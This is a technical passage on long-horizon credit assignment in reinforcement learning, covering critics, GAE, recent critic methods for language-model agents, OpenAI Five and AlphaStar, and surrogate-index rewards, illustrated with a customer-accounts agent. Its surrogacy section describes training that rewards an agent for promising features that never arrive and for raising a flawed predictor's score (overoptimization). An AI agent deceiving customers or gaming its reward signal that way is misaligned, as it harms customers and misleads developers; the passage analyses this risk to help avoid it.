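The developer who waits gets a very noisy signal, since real returns vary between customers with a standard deviation of about $420. On average, training on those returns still discourages the credits. Using the critic instead gives the developer a steady signal a year earlier, but training on that signal encourages the credits.

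### Baseline or target

Both columns use the critic's first prediction, the $780. The right-hand column subtracts it from the real return, which is GAE with $\lambda = 1$. Here the critic is only a *baseline*, a number for comparison. If it had predicted $900 instead of $780, every action open to the agent at two o'clock would have lost $120 of advantage, and none would have gained on the others. The policy gradient shows why this does no systematic harm. A baseline contributes

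$$V(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = V(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1. A bad baseline makes training noisier but leaves unchanged what it rewards.

The left-hand column is GAE with $\lambda = 0$, which uses the one-step error $\delta_t$ as the advantage. The target then includes the critic's second prediction, $V(s_{t+1})$. Because the action influences $s_{t+1}$, an error in $V(s_{t+1})$ favours some actions over others. The critic is now part of the reward, so its $60 overestimate for cheerful customers rewards the agent for making customers cheerful.

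A baseline leaves the renewals inside what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, because the update happens only after they are known. With bootstrapping, the developer can update the agent without waiting for them. If the developer refits the critic each year as renewals come in, the results of the agent's work in March still affect training indirectly, by changing what the critic predicts for similar customers later.

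A poor critic can be worse than no estimate at all. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), system crashes cut some training rollouts short. In standard theory, the critic's prediction stands in for the missing rewards, but counting those rewards as zero gave faster learning and a higher final success rate. This wouldn't work for the accounts agent, because all of its rollouts stop before the renewals. If everything later counted as zero, the $20 credit and any other effort to keep a customer would only lower the agent's reward.

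### Why critics went out of use and came back

Developers dropped critics partly to save memory and, according to *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), partly because they judged critics' estimates too unreliable to be worth the trouble. A language-model critic usually starts as a copy of the policy with an untrained output layer, so its first predictions are close to arbitrary. In the *Darwin Mobile Agent* experiments, a randomly initialised critic immediately ruined the policy unless the critic had a warm-up period first.

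The training recipe may be partly to blame. Li and colleagues' early runs failed both with and without outcome rewards when they took 2 to 16 gradient steps on parts of each batch. With a single step on the full batch, both kinds of run stayed stable for hundreds of updates.

The groups of attempts that GRPO needs are slow or impossible to collect on long agent tasks, so the single-rollout method behind GLM-5.2 brought back the critic. To keep the critic accurate, the method trains it on a large body of data in advance, updates it twice for every policy update, and freezes its attention layers, where most of the instability arose. It also skips tool output when computing advantages, because the agent didn't write that text. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 23.0% to 29.8% with this method and to 27.0% with GRPO using the same clipping.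 In an ablation, replacing the critic with a running average of each task's last eight rewards did clearly worse.

Pretraining the critic matters, but outsiders can't copy this step because the pretrained critic is not public. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced the method without it. The critic then did worse than GRPO on single-turn reasoning and better on multi-turn agent tasks, though only after a slow start. *Li²SAO* therefore compares groups of attempts while the critic is still poor, then switches to single attempts. Venkatraman and colleagues make the same transition gradually. Their baseline is a weighted average of the group's result and the critic's prediction, and they reset the weight after each batch based on which has predicted returns better. This beat a plain critic on all four tasks they tried.

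### Why predicting outcomes is easier than judging actions

A critic may be accurate about how likely a customer is to renew but not about whether the last email helped. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested this by returning to the same point in a task, trying different actions, and finishing the task several times after each. They then checked whether a PPO critic ranked the actions in the same order as the real results. The rankings matched less often as the outcome got further away, and at the longest distances they were close to chance. The tasks came from ALFWorld and WebShop, so the longest distances were only a few dozen steps.

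That agrees with the near-random critics that Wang and colleagues found in *TPPO*. Their modified critic predicts how much each token changes the log-odds of success, then adds up these changes and converts the sum into a probability. With the policy held fixed, it predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, up from 50.7%. Average mathematics scores rose by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 for an 8-billion-parameter one, although the new critic also used a different loss function from the PPO critic it was compared with.

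Liu and colleagues instead give the critic a second output, $p_t$, the probability that the agent will eventually complete the task. Their *Success-GAE* credits an action with the changes in that probability from then on:

$$\hat{A}^S_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda_S^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l})$$

The last $p$ is the real outcome, 1 or 0. The method multiplies this credit by a reliability weight between 0 and 1, then adds the result to the ordinary advantage. The weight is the product of two scores: the fraction by which the critic's Brier score improves on always predicting the average success rate, and the *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. If the average success rate is 80%, always predicting 80% gives a Brier score of 0.16. A critic with a Brier score of 0.12 improves on that by 25%. If its explained variance is also 0.25,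 its weight is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, so a mediocre critic has little effect on the advantage.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the full method reached 97.4% on ALFWorld and 83.8% on WebShop, against 80.4% and 68.7% for PPO. Ablations with Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks give a more mixed picture of the reason:

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |
| Full method | 51.75 | 49.12 |
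| Without the reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| Without success credit | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| With success credit from one step only | 39.75 | 31.14 |

Success credit accounts for only about 5 points of the gain on each benchmark. Most of the gain remains without it, perhaps because learning to predict success improves the critic in general. In the last row, which is the most relevant to bootstrapping, using only the immediate change in the critic's prediction was much worse than giving no success credit. The multi-step version, in which the real outcome contributes to the credit for every action, works better.

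### Better information for the critic

A critic can be given information that the agent doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues call such a critic a *privileged value function*. While the agent solves a Sudoku one cell at a time, the critic has the solved grid, so it only has to check whether the agent's entries match. When the agent has to work out a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, the critic is given three other attempts and their scores instead of the answer.

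The privileged critic serves only as a baseline, so the extra information it receives can't change what training rewards, provided that the agent's current action doesn't influence that information. Training with this critic gave the highest rewards in all four experiments. Its lead was largest in Sudoku, where an ordinary critic did worse than a simple group average. The models had only 4 billion parameters, and each result is based on two or three runs.

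A developer who had stored one of the accounts agent's rollouts for a year could add to the critic's input that the customer's company had merged in the summer, which would remove some of the luck from the comparison. Adding the customer's complaint in May would be a mistake, because the agent's work in March may have caused it, and the baseline would then cancel the blame for that work.

More attempts can also improve a critic. Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, return to intermediate points in a task and let the agent finish it again from there. The points are the moments when the agent summarises its work and continues from the summary. The new evidence is combined with the critic's prediction $V$ as if that prediction were one more observation:

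$$\tilde{V} = \frac{V + n\,\bar{G}}{1 + n}$$

where $n$ is the number of continuations from that point and $\bar{G}$ is their average value. If the critic says 0.6 and one of three continuations succeeds, the refined value is (0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.4. The change in refined value between two summaries becomes the advantage of everything the agent did between them, and $\bar{G}$ becomes the critic's next training target.

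Continuations are expensive, so FOCUS runs the next one wherever it should reduce the critic's error most. After $N$ completed continuations from a point, the expected benefit of another is

$$g = \frac{2\hat{e}^2 + (N-1)\,\hat{\sigma}^2}{(1+N)^3}$$

where $\hat{e}^2$ is the critic's estimated squared error there and $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is the estimated variance of the outcomes. If the critic predicted 0.9 at two points and the only continuation failed at one and succeeded at the other, the benefit is about 16 times greater at the point with the failure.

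Jiang and colleagues compared FOCUS, GRPO and VinePPO (which estimates values from extra continuations without a critic) under the same generation budget. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, FOCUS scored 55.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions, against 48.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for VinePPO. On DeonticBench, which asks the agent to apply statutes to cases, the scores were 56.5%, 52.4% and 49.4% respectively. Placing the continuations at random gave a DeonticBench score of 52.7%, so nearly all of the gain over GRPO there depended on choosing where to place them. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the lead over GRPO shrank to 2 points, within the margin of error.

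### Valuing actions the agent did not take

The agent takes only one action in each situation, and the critic never sees where the others would have led. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, fill that gap with a *world model*, a second model trained to predict what the environment will show after an action. Their method, WM-PPO, works like this at each step:

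1. The policy proposes four actions and carries out the first.
2. The world model predicts the next observation for each distinct proposal.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted situation.
4. Training makes the proposal with the highest estimate more likely and the others less likely.
5. The average of the four estimates becomes an extra training target for the critic.

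Before the method was applied, a PPO critic ordered only 57% of pairs of actions correctly, though this rose to 71% in the quarter of pairs where its value estimates differed most. WM-PPO therefore scales steps 4 and 5 by how often the critic has recently ordered pairs with a similar difference correctly. To measure this, it replays part of an attempt, takes a different action and continues to the real result.

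| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO with the same replayed branches | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Adding comparisons between proposals | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| Adding the critic's extra target | 87.5% | 52.9% |

The figures are averages of three runs with roughly equal amounts of real interaction. On ALFWorld, more than half of the improvement came from the branches. On ScienceWorld, a harder set of simulated school experiments, the branches hardly helped, and nearly all of the improvement came from the predicted consequences. The method used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours as PPO.

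In an early test on ALFWorld, the world model's predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the next observation followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% when it revealed something new. A customer's reply nearly always contains something new. Like FOCUS, WM-PPO depends on returning to an earlier moment and playing attempts to the end, so it makes better use of outcomes but doesn't make them arrive sooner.

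### Training without the ending

Two methods from September 2026 train on unfinished work. In *Trust the Critic More*, Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026) cut a stored attempt at an olympiad proof at a random place and have a 4-billion-parameter model write 16 continuations from there. Each continuation is at most 10,000 tokens, while a full attempt can run to 50,000. The critic scores the point each continuation has reached, and the continuation's advantage is its score minus the group's average. To the researchers' knowledge, this is the first use of $\lambda = 0$ in training a language model on checkable tasks.

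The researchers trust the critic only on problems where its recent error was small and the policy has succeeded at least once. They still finish the attempts on a quarter of those problems to check the critic. The model scored 20.57% on a set of 60 problems, compared with 18.50% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. The restrictions were necessary, because learning stalled when the researchers trusted the critic on every problem. With continuations of 2,000 tokens, the score peaked at 16.62% and then fell, probably because small amounts of progress are harder for a critic to evaluate.

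Li and colleagues used a frozen critic as the only source of reward. They first trained the critic on about 560,000 attempts at mathematics problems that a checker had marked right or wrong, then continued training the policy without the checker. The reward was a pass or fail based on the critic's score, which stopped the policy from gaining reward by changing the length of its answers. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which left about half the attempts unfinished, the policy did better than one trained by ordinary PPO under the same limit, and its training took 19% fewer GPU-hours.

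These are the best demonstrations so far that a language model can learn from a critic's estimate of how an unfinished attempt would end. In both cases, the critic had learned from many complete attempts at the same kind of problem. Wen and colleagues call this reliance on complete attempts their method's largest limitation, because the method has to return to each problem and finish some attempts to check the critic's accuracy.

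### Data from beyond the longest rollout

Bootstrapping can't create information about the future. Suppose the developer stops every rollout at close of business and never records whether customers renew. No reward arrives during the day, so TD learning only trains each prediction to match the next, and the last prediction has no target. A critic that predicts a 10% chance of renewal for every customer has no error at any step, and neither does one that predicts 90%. At least some predictions have to be trained on actual renewals and cancellations.

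The obvious training data for the critic is the company's own records, which contain years of complaints, discounts and renewals from when human account managers did the work. If those managers kept their promises and the agent forgets its own, the critic will overrate the agent's promises. Stored rollouts from earlier versions of the agent are closer to the current policy, but there are fewer of them and the newest are a year old.

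TD learning can use fresher data. At any time, the agent is handling some customers in the first month of their contracts, some in the sixth and some in the last. A single month of records shows how customers at each stage change by the next month and which of those at the end renew. TD learning can combine these observations into a forecast for a whole year without following any customer for more than a month. Demographers calculate life expectancy in much the same way, by combining this year's death rates at every age.

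The joined forecast has two weaknesses. Errors can add up. If twelve monthly links are each one percentage point too optimistic, the full forecast is about twelve points too high. Each link also has to carry forward all the information that matters later. If the agent promises a refund in March and the April records don't mention it, the critic can't connect the promise to a cancellation in the autumn.

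A simulator could supply complete years, but they would reflect its designers' assumptions about customers. Developers could also use general-purpose critics. *SPO++* (2026) describes one called V0, a frozen model that predicts the chance of success from the task alone. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest training critics on data from many different policies and reusing them across training runs. A critic that sees only the task could predict which customers are likely to stay. Its prediction would make a reasonable baseline, but if it were used as the target, the agent would get the same reward whatever it did.

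### Checking the critic

The basic check is to take the customers the critic gave about an 80% chance of renewing and see whether about 80% did. With 400 such customers, the standard error of the observed rate is 2 percentage points. A critic used as a target must pass this test, but passing isn't enough, because a critic that gives every customer the company's average renewal rate also passes.

After reading 256 tokens of each attempt, Li and colleagues' critic ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 96% of the time when the attempts were at different problems, mostly by recognising which problems were easy. But when the attempts were at the same problem, its accuracy was close to chance, and it reached 84% only after 4,096 tokens. Good ranking also didn't guarantee usable probabilities. Across nine saved versions of the critic, the best cut-off between success and failure ranged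 from 0.46 to 1.08, although the scale should have run from 0 to 1.

Explained variance can hide the same problem. If a phone call raises a customer's chance of renewing from 80% to 83% and half of all customers get one, a critic that predicted the call's effect perfectly, and nothing else, would explain about 0.15% of the variance in renewals. A developer couldn't tell from explained variance whether the critic had learned the effect of calls. As with hindsight credit, the direct test is to compare the critic's predictions with the results of randomly assigned calls.

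All of these checks use renewals, so they measure the critic as it was a year ago. A partial check is available much sooner. If the critic's forecasts are sound, later news should raise them about as much as it lowers them, so the average for a large group of customers should stay roughly level. If the average for the March customers has fallen from 80% to 74% by June, and neither the agent nor the market has changed, at least one of those figures is wrong, and the developer can see this nine months before the contracts come up for renewal. This check would miss an error that stays the same all year, such as rating every customer ten points too high from March until the day before renewal.

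## Long horizons in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, two game-playing agents from 2019, are the best-documented cases of behaviour learned over spans much longer than the recorded segments of play used in training. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0 at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army. In both cases, a critic had to connect early moves to a result that came thousands of actions later.

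### Learning a 40-minute game from 34-second segments

OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 18,000 times in a 40-minute game. It learned through PPO, mostly by playing against copies of itself. The machines running the games sent data to the trainer every 256 actions, or 34 seconds of play, and the trainer cut the data into samples of 16 actions. The agent's network passed a memory from one action to the next. To adjust what that memory stored, training traced its effects only within a single sample, which covered about two seconds of play.

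Most segments ended long before the game did, so the critic's prediction replaced the rewards from the rest of the game. The advantage estimates relied on the critic even before a segment ended. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the one-step error from 20 actions later has a weight of only 36% in an action's advantage, and the error from 256 actions later has a weight of about two millionths. Berner and colleagues therefore judged that stopping at 256 actions lost relatively little.

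Only the last segment of a game trained the critic directly on the win or loss. Over many games, temporal-difference learning carried that information back through the 70 or so segments to the opening moves.

OpenAI Five did not use hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns routines of many steps and chooses among them. OpenAI (2018) had expected long horizons to require something new, such as this method.

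### Why OpenAI stopped waiting for games to finish

Early in the OpenAI Five project, the machines playing the games finished each one before sending any data to the trainer. Games ran at about half speed and could take two hours. By the time the trainer used the data, it could be several hours old and thousands of gradient steps out of date. Berner and colleagues found that training on such old data was often useless or harmful.

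In the final design of OpenAI Five, the researchers aimed to keep data no more than one version old. A version is the set of weights published after every 32 gradient steps. When they made the data about eight versions old, early training slowed significantly, even though this delayed the data by only a few minutes in a project of many months. Taylor and Taylor suggest a limit of eight updates for language models, but the two figures are not directly comparable, since eight versions of OpenAI Five are 256 gradient steps.

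Training on each sample two or three times could also double the time needed to reach a given skill level. At about six times, the agent seemed to stop improving while still worse than a simple hand-written program. Those runs had fewer games in progress, so less varied data may partly explain the result. Still, it should worry a developer who has waited a year for a few thousand renewals and hopes to train on each one many times.

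### The horizon experiment

To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds ($\gamma = 0.9993$) and continued its training with horizons from 45 seconds to 12 minutes. Versions trained with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, up to the longest horizon tried, though the gains became smaller. The researchers concluded that training could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes.

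The final OpenAI Five had a slightly longer horizon. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give its discount factor as $\gamma = 1 - 1/6300$. By the formula for the effective horizon, that is

$$H = 0.133 \times 6300 \approx 840 \text{ seconds}$$

or 14 minutes. This is about 25 times the length of a segment and 400 times the length of a sample, but still well short of a whole game:

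| Agent or experiment | Horizon | Weight of a win 40 minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, early in training | 1 minute | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Starting agent in the horizon experiment | 3 minutes | 0.0002% |
| Rerun, a second agent trained from scratch | 6 minutes | 0.13% |
| Longest horizon in the experiment | 12 minutes | 3.6% |
| Final OpenAI Five | 14 minutes | 5.7% |
| Version rewarded only for winning or losing | 1 hour | 51% |

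Rerun had less than half the horizon of the final OpenAI Five but won over 98% of its games against it. Rerun had the advantage of training on the final version of the game and code from the start, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the horizon. But it shows that an agent could reach that level without OpenAI Five's last horizon increase, which Berner and colleagues list among the changes that proved unimportant.

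Lengthening the horizon also changed what training rewarded, giving more weight to winning and destroying buildings relative to collecting gold in the next few seconds. The higher win rates show that training could use these later rewards, but they don't show that it linked any particular move to a consequence 12 minutes later.

OpenAI lengthened the horizon gradually. In a 2018 run, it raised $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which increased the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO experiments was half a second. A likely reason to start short is that the critic learns partly from its own predictions, and a shorter horizon discounts the errors in them more heavily. Over a 34-second segment, a one-minute horizon shrinks an error in the critic's last prediction to 57% of its size, while a 14-minute horizon shrinks it only to 96%. *Short-to-Long*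 (2026) deals with the same problem by learning features at several horizons while the agent still pursues a single long-horizon objective. This improved results on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

Language-model agents seem to benefit from gradual lengthening too. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that web agents allowed 20 steps per task learned more slowly than those with lower limits, because credit assignment was noisier, but eventually did better on a complex website that required exploration. The paper recommends raising the limit during training. *h1* proves that, in its simplified model of long tasks, gradual lengthening is equivalent to rewarding every step. OpenAI Five had both a growing horizon and frequent rewards.

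### The part played by shaped rewards

Throughout the game, OpenAI Five received rewards for gaining gold and experience, staying healthy and destroying buildings. A win was worth 5 points, and destroying one barracks, a building in the enemy's base, was worth 6. All rewards except the win shrank by 40% every ten minutes, so a barracks destroyed after 30 minutes was worth 1.3 points. Berner and colleagues based this scheme loosely on potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing which policy is best, but their version does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

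They also trained an agent only on wins and losses, with a horizon of one hour. It consistently beat the hand-written program but learned far more slowly than the version with shaped rewards. The researchers watched its games and judged that it had learned to coordinate fights late in the game but played less effectively at the beginning. This would be expected if learning spreads backward from the result and had not yet reached the opening.

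Training on shaped rewards can also miss improvements. A team member found by accident that setting 128 of OpenAI Five's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Berner and colleagues think training did not find this change because the change left the shaped reward about the same.

The rewards also make it harder to tell from OpenAI Five's behaviour whether it was optimising over a long horizon. The agent often gave up immediate gold to group its heroes and attack towers, and OpenAI took this as a sign of long-horizon optimisation. But destroying a tower also brought a reward, so the agent could have learned this tactic from rewards a minute or two away.

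### AlphaStar's reward for the result

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They did not discount rewards, "to accurately reflect the true goal of winning games". The games lasted about ten minutes.

AlphaStar learned from human games as well as from the results of its own. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent starting without prior knowledge would have had almost no chance of finding successful strategies. So the researchers first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84% of players. During reinforcement learning, they penalised it for deviating from the imitation policy. In some games, they also added pseudo-rewards for constructing buildings and units in the same order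 as a human player had.

Each pseudo-reward had its own value function, so the critic for winning predicted only the result of the game. The policy still learned from a weighted mixture of all the rewards. With the same arrangement, the developer of an accounts agent could reward quick replies without including that reward in what the renewal critic predicts, although training would still push the agent to reply quickly.

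StarCraft players can see only part of the map. During training, AlphaStar's critic also received the opponent's observations, much as Venkatraman and colleagues' privileged critic received the solved Sudoku. In a simplified test on one map, the agent won 82% of its games when the critic had this information and 22% when it didn't. AlphaStar doesn't use its critic during matches, so it had no extra information about its human opponents.

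A second set of tests compared ways of learning from games played by older versions of the policy. With V-trace, which caps the importance ratios, the agent won 49% of its games. Training the critic by temporal-difference learning without that correction raised this to 73%. Adding an *upgoing* policy update raised it to 82%. That update uses the return

$$G^U_t = R_{t+1} + \begin{cases} G^U_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}) \\ V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

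The return uses the game's actual rewards as long as each next action is at least as good as the policy's average, then switches to the critic's prediction at the first worse action. If an accounts agent settles a complaint well in March and sends a careless email in June, the email doesn't reduce the credit for the March work. But the March work may have caused the June mistake. If the agent promised something in March that it could not deliver, the return doesn't penalize the promise unless the critic has already learned to predict worse outcomes after such promises.

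### Reading plans from the agent's memory

An agent trained with a long horizon doesn't necessarily look ahead. A critic can make a good opening move more likely without the policy representing anything that happens later. Raiman and colleagues looked for signs of planning by training small networks, called hidden state decoders, to predict game events from OpenAI Five's memory. The events included a hero dying, reaching a place on the map or helping to destroy a building.

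The decoders trained on the same 34-second segments as the agent, so most of the events they had to predict lay outside the data. The label for time $t$ was

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. At the end of a segment, the decoder's own prediction replaced the missing label. With $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$, an event 60 seconds away has an ideal label of 0.61. If the decoder predicts 0.61 at the end of a segment, the label at the start is 0.46, which is correct for an event 94 seconds away. The decoder could therefore learn to predict further ahead than any segment lasted, just as the critic did.

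Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. The decoders could predict the destruction of buildings earlier when they read the memory of more fully trained agents. In the first match against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second match, they predicted an attack on another tower until an enemy hero came to defend it, when the prediction disappeared. Other predictions were wrong, including one that a hero would die, when in fact it narrowly escaped. The researchers conclude that the agent planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

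The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The memory also held information about where the heroes were and what they were doing, and five heroes walking toward a tower are likely to attack it whether or not they have a plan, so the decoders may have been reading the heroes' current behavior instead of a plan. Comparing them with decoders that read only the current observations would help separate the two explanations, but Raiman and colleagues report no such comparison. They also did not change the memory to see whether the agent then chose a different target.

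Even if the agent had a real plan, the plan wouldn't show what the agent valued. The decoders also predicted when the enemy would destroy the agent's own buildings, which reduced its reward. So information about a future event in the agent's memory can't show that the agent wants that event, or that it values anything beyond its rewards.

### From games to customers

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months (OpenAI, 2019), or nearly 600 million 40-minute games. Each agent in an earlier version of AlphaStar had up to 200 years of play during 14 days of training, according to DeepMind, as quoted by bit-tech. A company with 100,000 customers on annual contracts would need almost 6,000 years to collect 600 million renewal decisions. A language model would probably need far fewer, because it starts with broad knowledge, while OpenAI Five started with random weights. But OpenAI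 warns that gathering so much experience can be impractical outside a game or simulation. Berner and colleagues expect OpenAI Five's methods to work for two-team contests that a developer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies.

Dota's rules changed during training. OpenAI moved its agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. It could do this because the new version implemented the new rules exactly and could run many games at once. By contrast, if a competitor cuts its prices, the developer of an accounts agent has no copy of the changed market to train the agent in.

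In training, every game also ended in a result that the critic could learn from. But when OpenAI let the public play, 3,140 of OpenAI Five's 7,215 wins were games that the human players abandoned. Counting these as wins was probably right in most cases, since people often quit when they are losing. A developer who similarly has to guess the outcomes for customers who stopped replying would be training the agent partly on guesses.

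## Rewards based on predicted outcomes

A company can't collect hundreds of millions of renewals, but it can predict whether each customer will renew from what they do in the first few weeks, and use the prediction as the reward. An *outcome predictor* is a separate model, simulation or judge that the developer can build and test before training starts. It can use events after the rollout, such as whether the customer still uses the product a month later. A critic also predicts outcomes, but from inside a rollout, and it usually keeps changing as the policy trains.

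### A predictor for renewals

The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Define the late outcome. It is 1 if the customer renews after a year and 0 if not.
2. Choose early signals. Thirty days after the agent's work, the developer checks whether the customer uses the product every week and whether a complaint is still open.
3. Fit the predictor on resolved cases. The developer takes 10,000 past customers whose contracts have come up and counts how many renewed for each combination of signals.
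4. Validate it on later cases. The developer tests the predictions on contracts that came up after those 10,000, and on the results of an old randomised experiment if the company has one.
5. Score rollouts. Thirty days after each rollout, the developer looks up the customers' signals and uses the predicted chance of renewal as the reward.
6. Refresh the predictor. Each month, the developer adds the contracts that have just come up and refits it.

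Suppose the agent arranges phone calls for a random half of its customers:

| Signals after 30 days | Past customers | Past renewal rate | Customers not called | Customers called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly use, no open complaint | 6,000 | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| Weekly use, open complaint | 1,000 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Less use, no open complaint | 2,000 | 65% | 20% | 16% |
| Less use, open complaint | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
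| Renewal rate overall | | 80% | 80% (predicted) | 83% (predicted) |

A customer in the top row yields a reward of 0.90. If comparable customers average 0.80, the agent's advantage for that customer is +0.10.

The predictions also vary much less than real renewals, which are all 0 or 1. So the developer needs only about 150 customers in each group for the 3-point benefit of calls to be twice its standard error, compared with about 1,300 when using real renewals. The results arrive after a month instead of a year. The incentivized episode includes the customer's behaviour during that month but not the renewal.

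### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, give the theory behind this kind of prediction. A *surrogate* is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. Their index combines several surrogates into one prediction:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

Here $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early signals and $X$ whatever the developer knew about the customer beforehand. The average is over past cases. If an experiment assigns an action $W$ at random, the estimated effect of the action is

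$$E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=1\,] - E[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W=0\,]$$

which for the phone calls is 83% − 80%. This equals the true effect on renewals under three conditions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the action is random, or depends only on $X$.
- *Surrogacy*: among customers with the same signals and background, those who received the action are no more or less likely to renew. This requires the action to affect renewal only through the measured signals.
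- *Comparability*: the signals predict renewal in the same way for the agent's customers as for the past ones.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the following nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index fitted at three other sites and applied to Riverside's first six quarters gave 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the benefit faded. But an index using only the first quarter gave 1.1, so a developer who measures signals too early can miss most of an effect.

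The good estimate also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Researchers can't test surrogacy with the early data alone, because the test requires late outcomes for people whose treatment they know.

### Why a new policy can break the index

Surrogacy can hold for one action and fail for another. Suppose the accounts agent starts promising customers that a missing feature will arrive by the autumn. Over the first 30 days, the promise improves the signals as much as a phone call does, so it raises the index by 3 points. The feature never arrives, and customers who heard the promise renew 10 points less often than others with the same signals. The promise therefore lowers renewals by about 7 points, but training still encourages it.

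If comparability holds, Athey and colleagues show that the true effect minus the estimated one is

$$E\left[\, d(S,X)\; \frac{\rho(S,X)\,(1-\rho(S,X))}{\rho(X)\,(1-\rho(X))} \right]$$

Here $d(S,X)$ is the difference the action makes among customers with the same signals, $\rho(S,X)$ is the share of those customers who received the action, and $\rho(X)$ is the share before taking the signals into account. If half of all customers hear the promise, the fraction averages about 0.99 in this example, because the signals are nearly the same whether or not a customer heard it. The index therefore misses nearly all of the 10-point harm. Adding a signal for unkept promises would help if past account managers also made promises they couldn't keep, since the predictor could then learn what happened to those customers.

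A new policy can also break comparability. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. The accounts agent could cause a similar problem by emailing every customer a weekly reminder to log in. Past customers who logged in weekly mostly found the product useful, but customers who get the reminder may log in only because of the email.

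The average signal can even improve while renewals fall, which is called the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that greatly increases engagement among users who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among those close to leaving.

A marketing team might use a predictor to compare six offers that people designed for good reasons, but a training run tries many thousands of variations. It reinforces whichever ones raise the prediction, even if they do so because the predictor is wrong (overoptimization). A predictor that passed every test on past customers can therefore fail on customers who deal with the policy it helped to train.

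### Tests against real long-term outcomes

The closest real case to the renewals example is in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020), which used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The first experiment, in August 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers and gave 806 of them a lower price for eight weeks. The signals were each subscriber's payments and reading in 20 sections of the website over the next six months. A model fitted to earlier subscribers used these signals to predict revenue over 18 months and three years.

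After 18 months, the researchers compared the discount policy learned from predictions with one learned from actual revenue. The two agreed on 72% of subscribers. The prediction-based policy earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not do detectably better than giving no discounts. An index based on one month of signals also failed, probably because the discount was still running and subscribers had not yet reacted to the price going back up.

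In a second experiment, in July 2019, the researchers tested six offers and kept some randomness in who received them so that they could update the policy. They refitted it on the new data alone, partly because they saw signs that subscribers' responses had changed in a year. The reported benefit of $4–5 million over three years is based on the index's predictions, so the 18-month comparison is stronger evidence.

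Yang and colleagues also point out that choosing between two actions requires only the correct sign of the difference, not its size. The same is roughly true of a policy gradient. If the predictor estimates half the true benefit of phone calls, training still makes calls more likely, but more slowly. If it gets the sign wrong, training makes them less likely.

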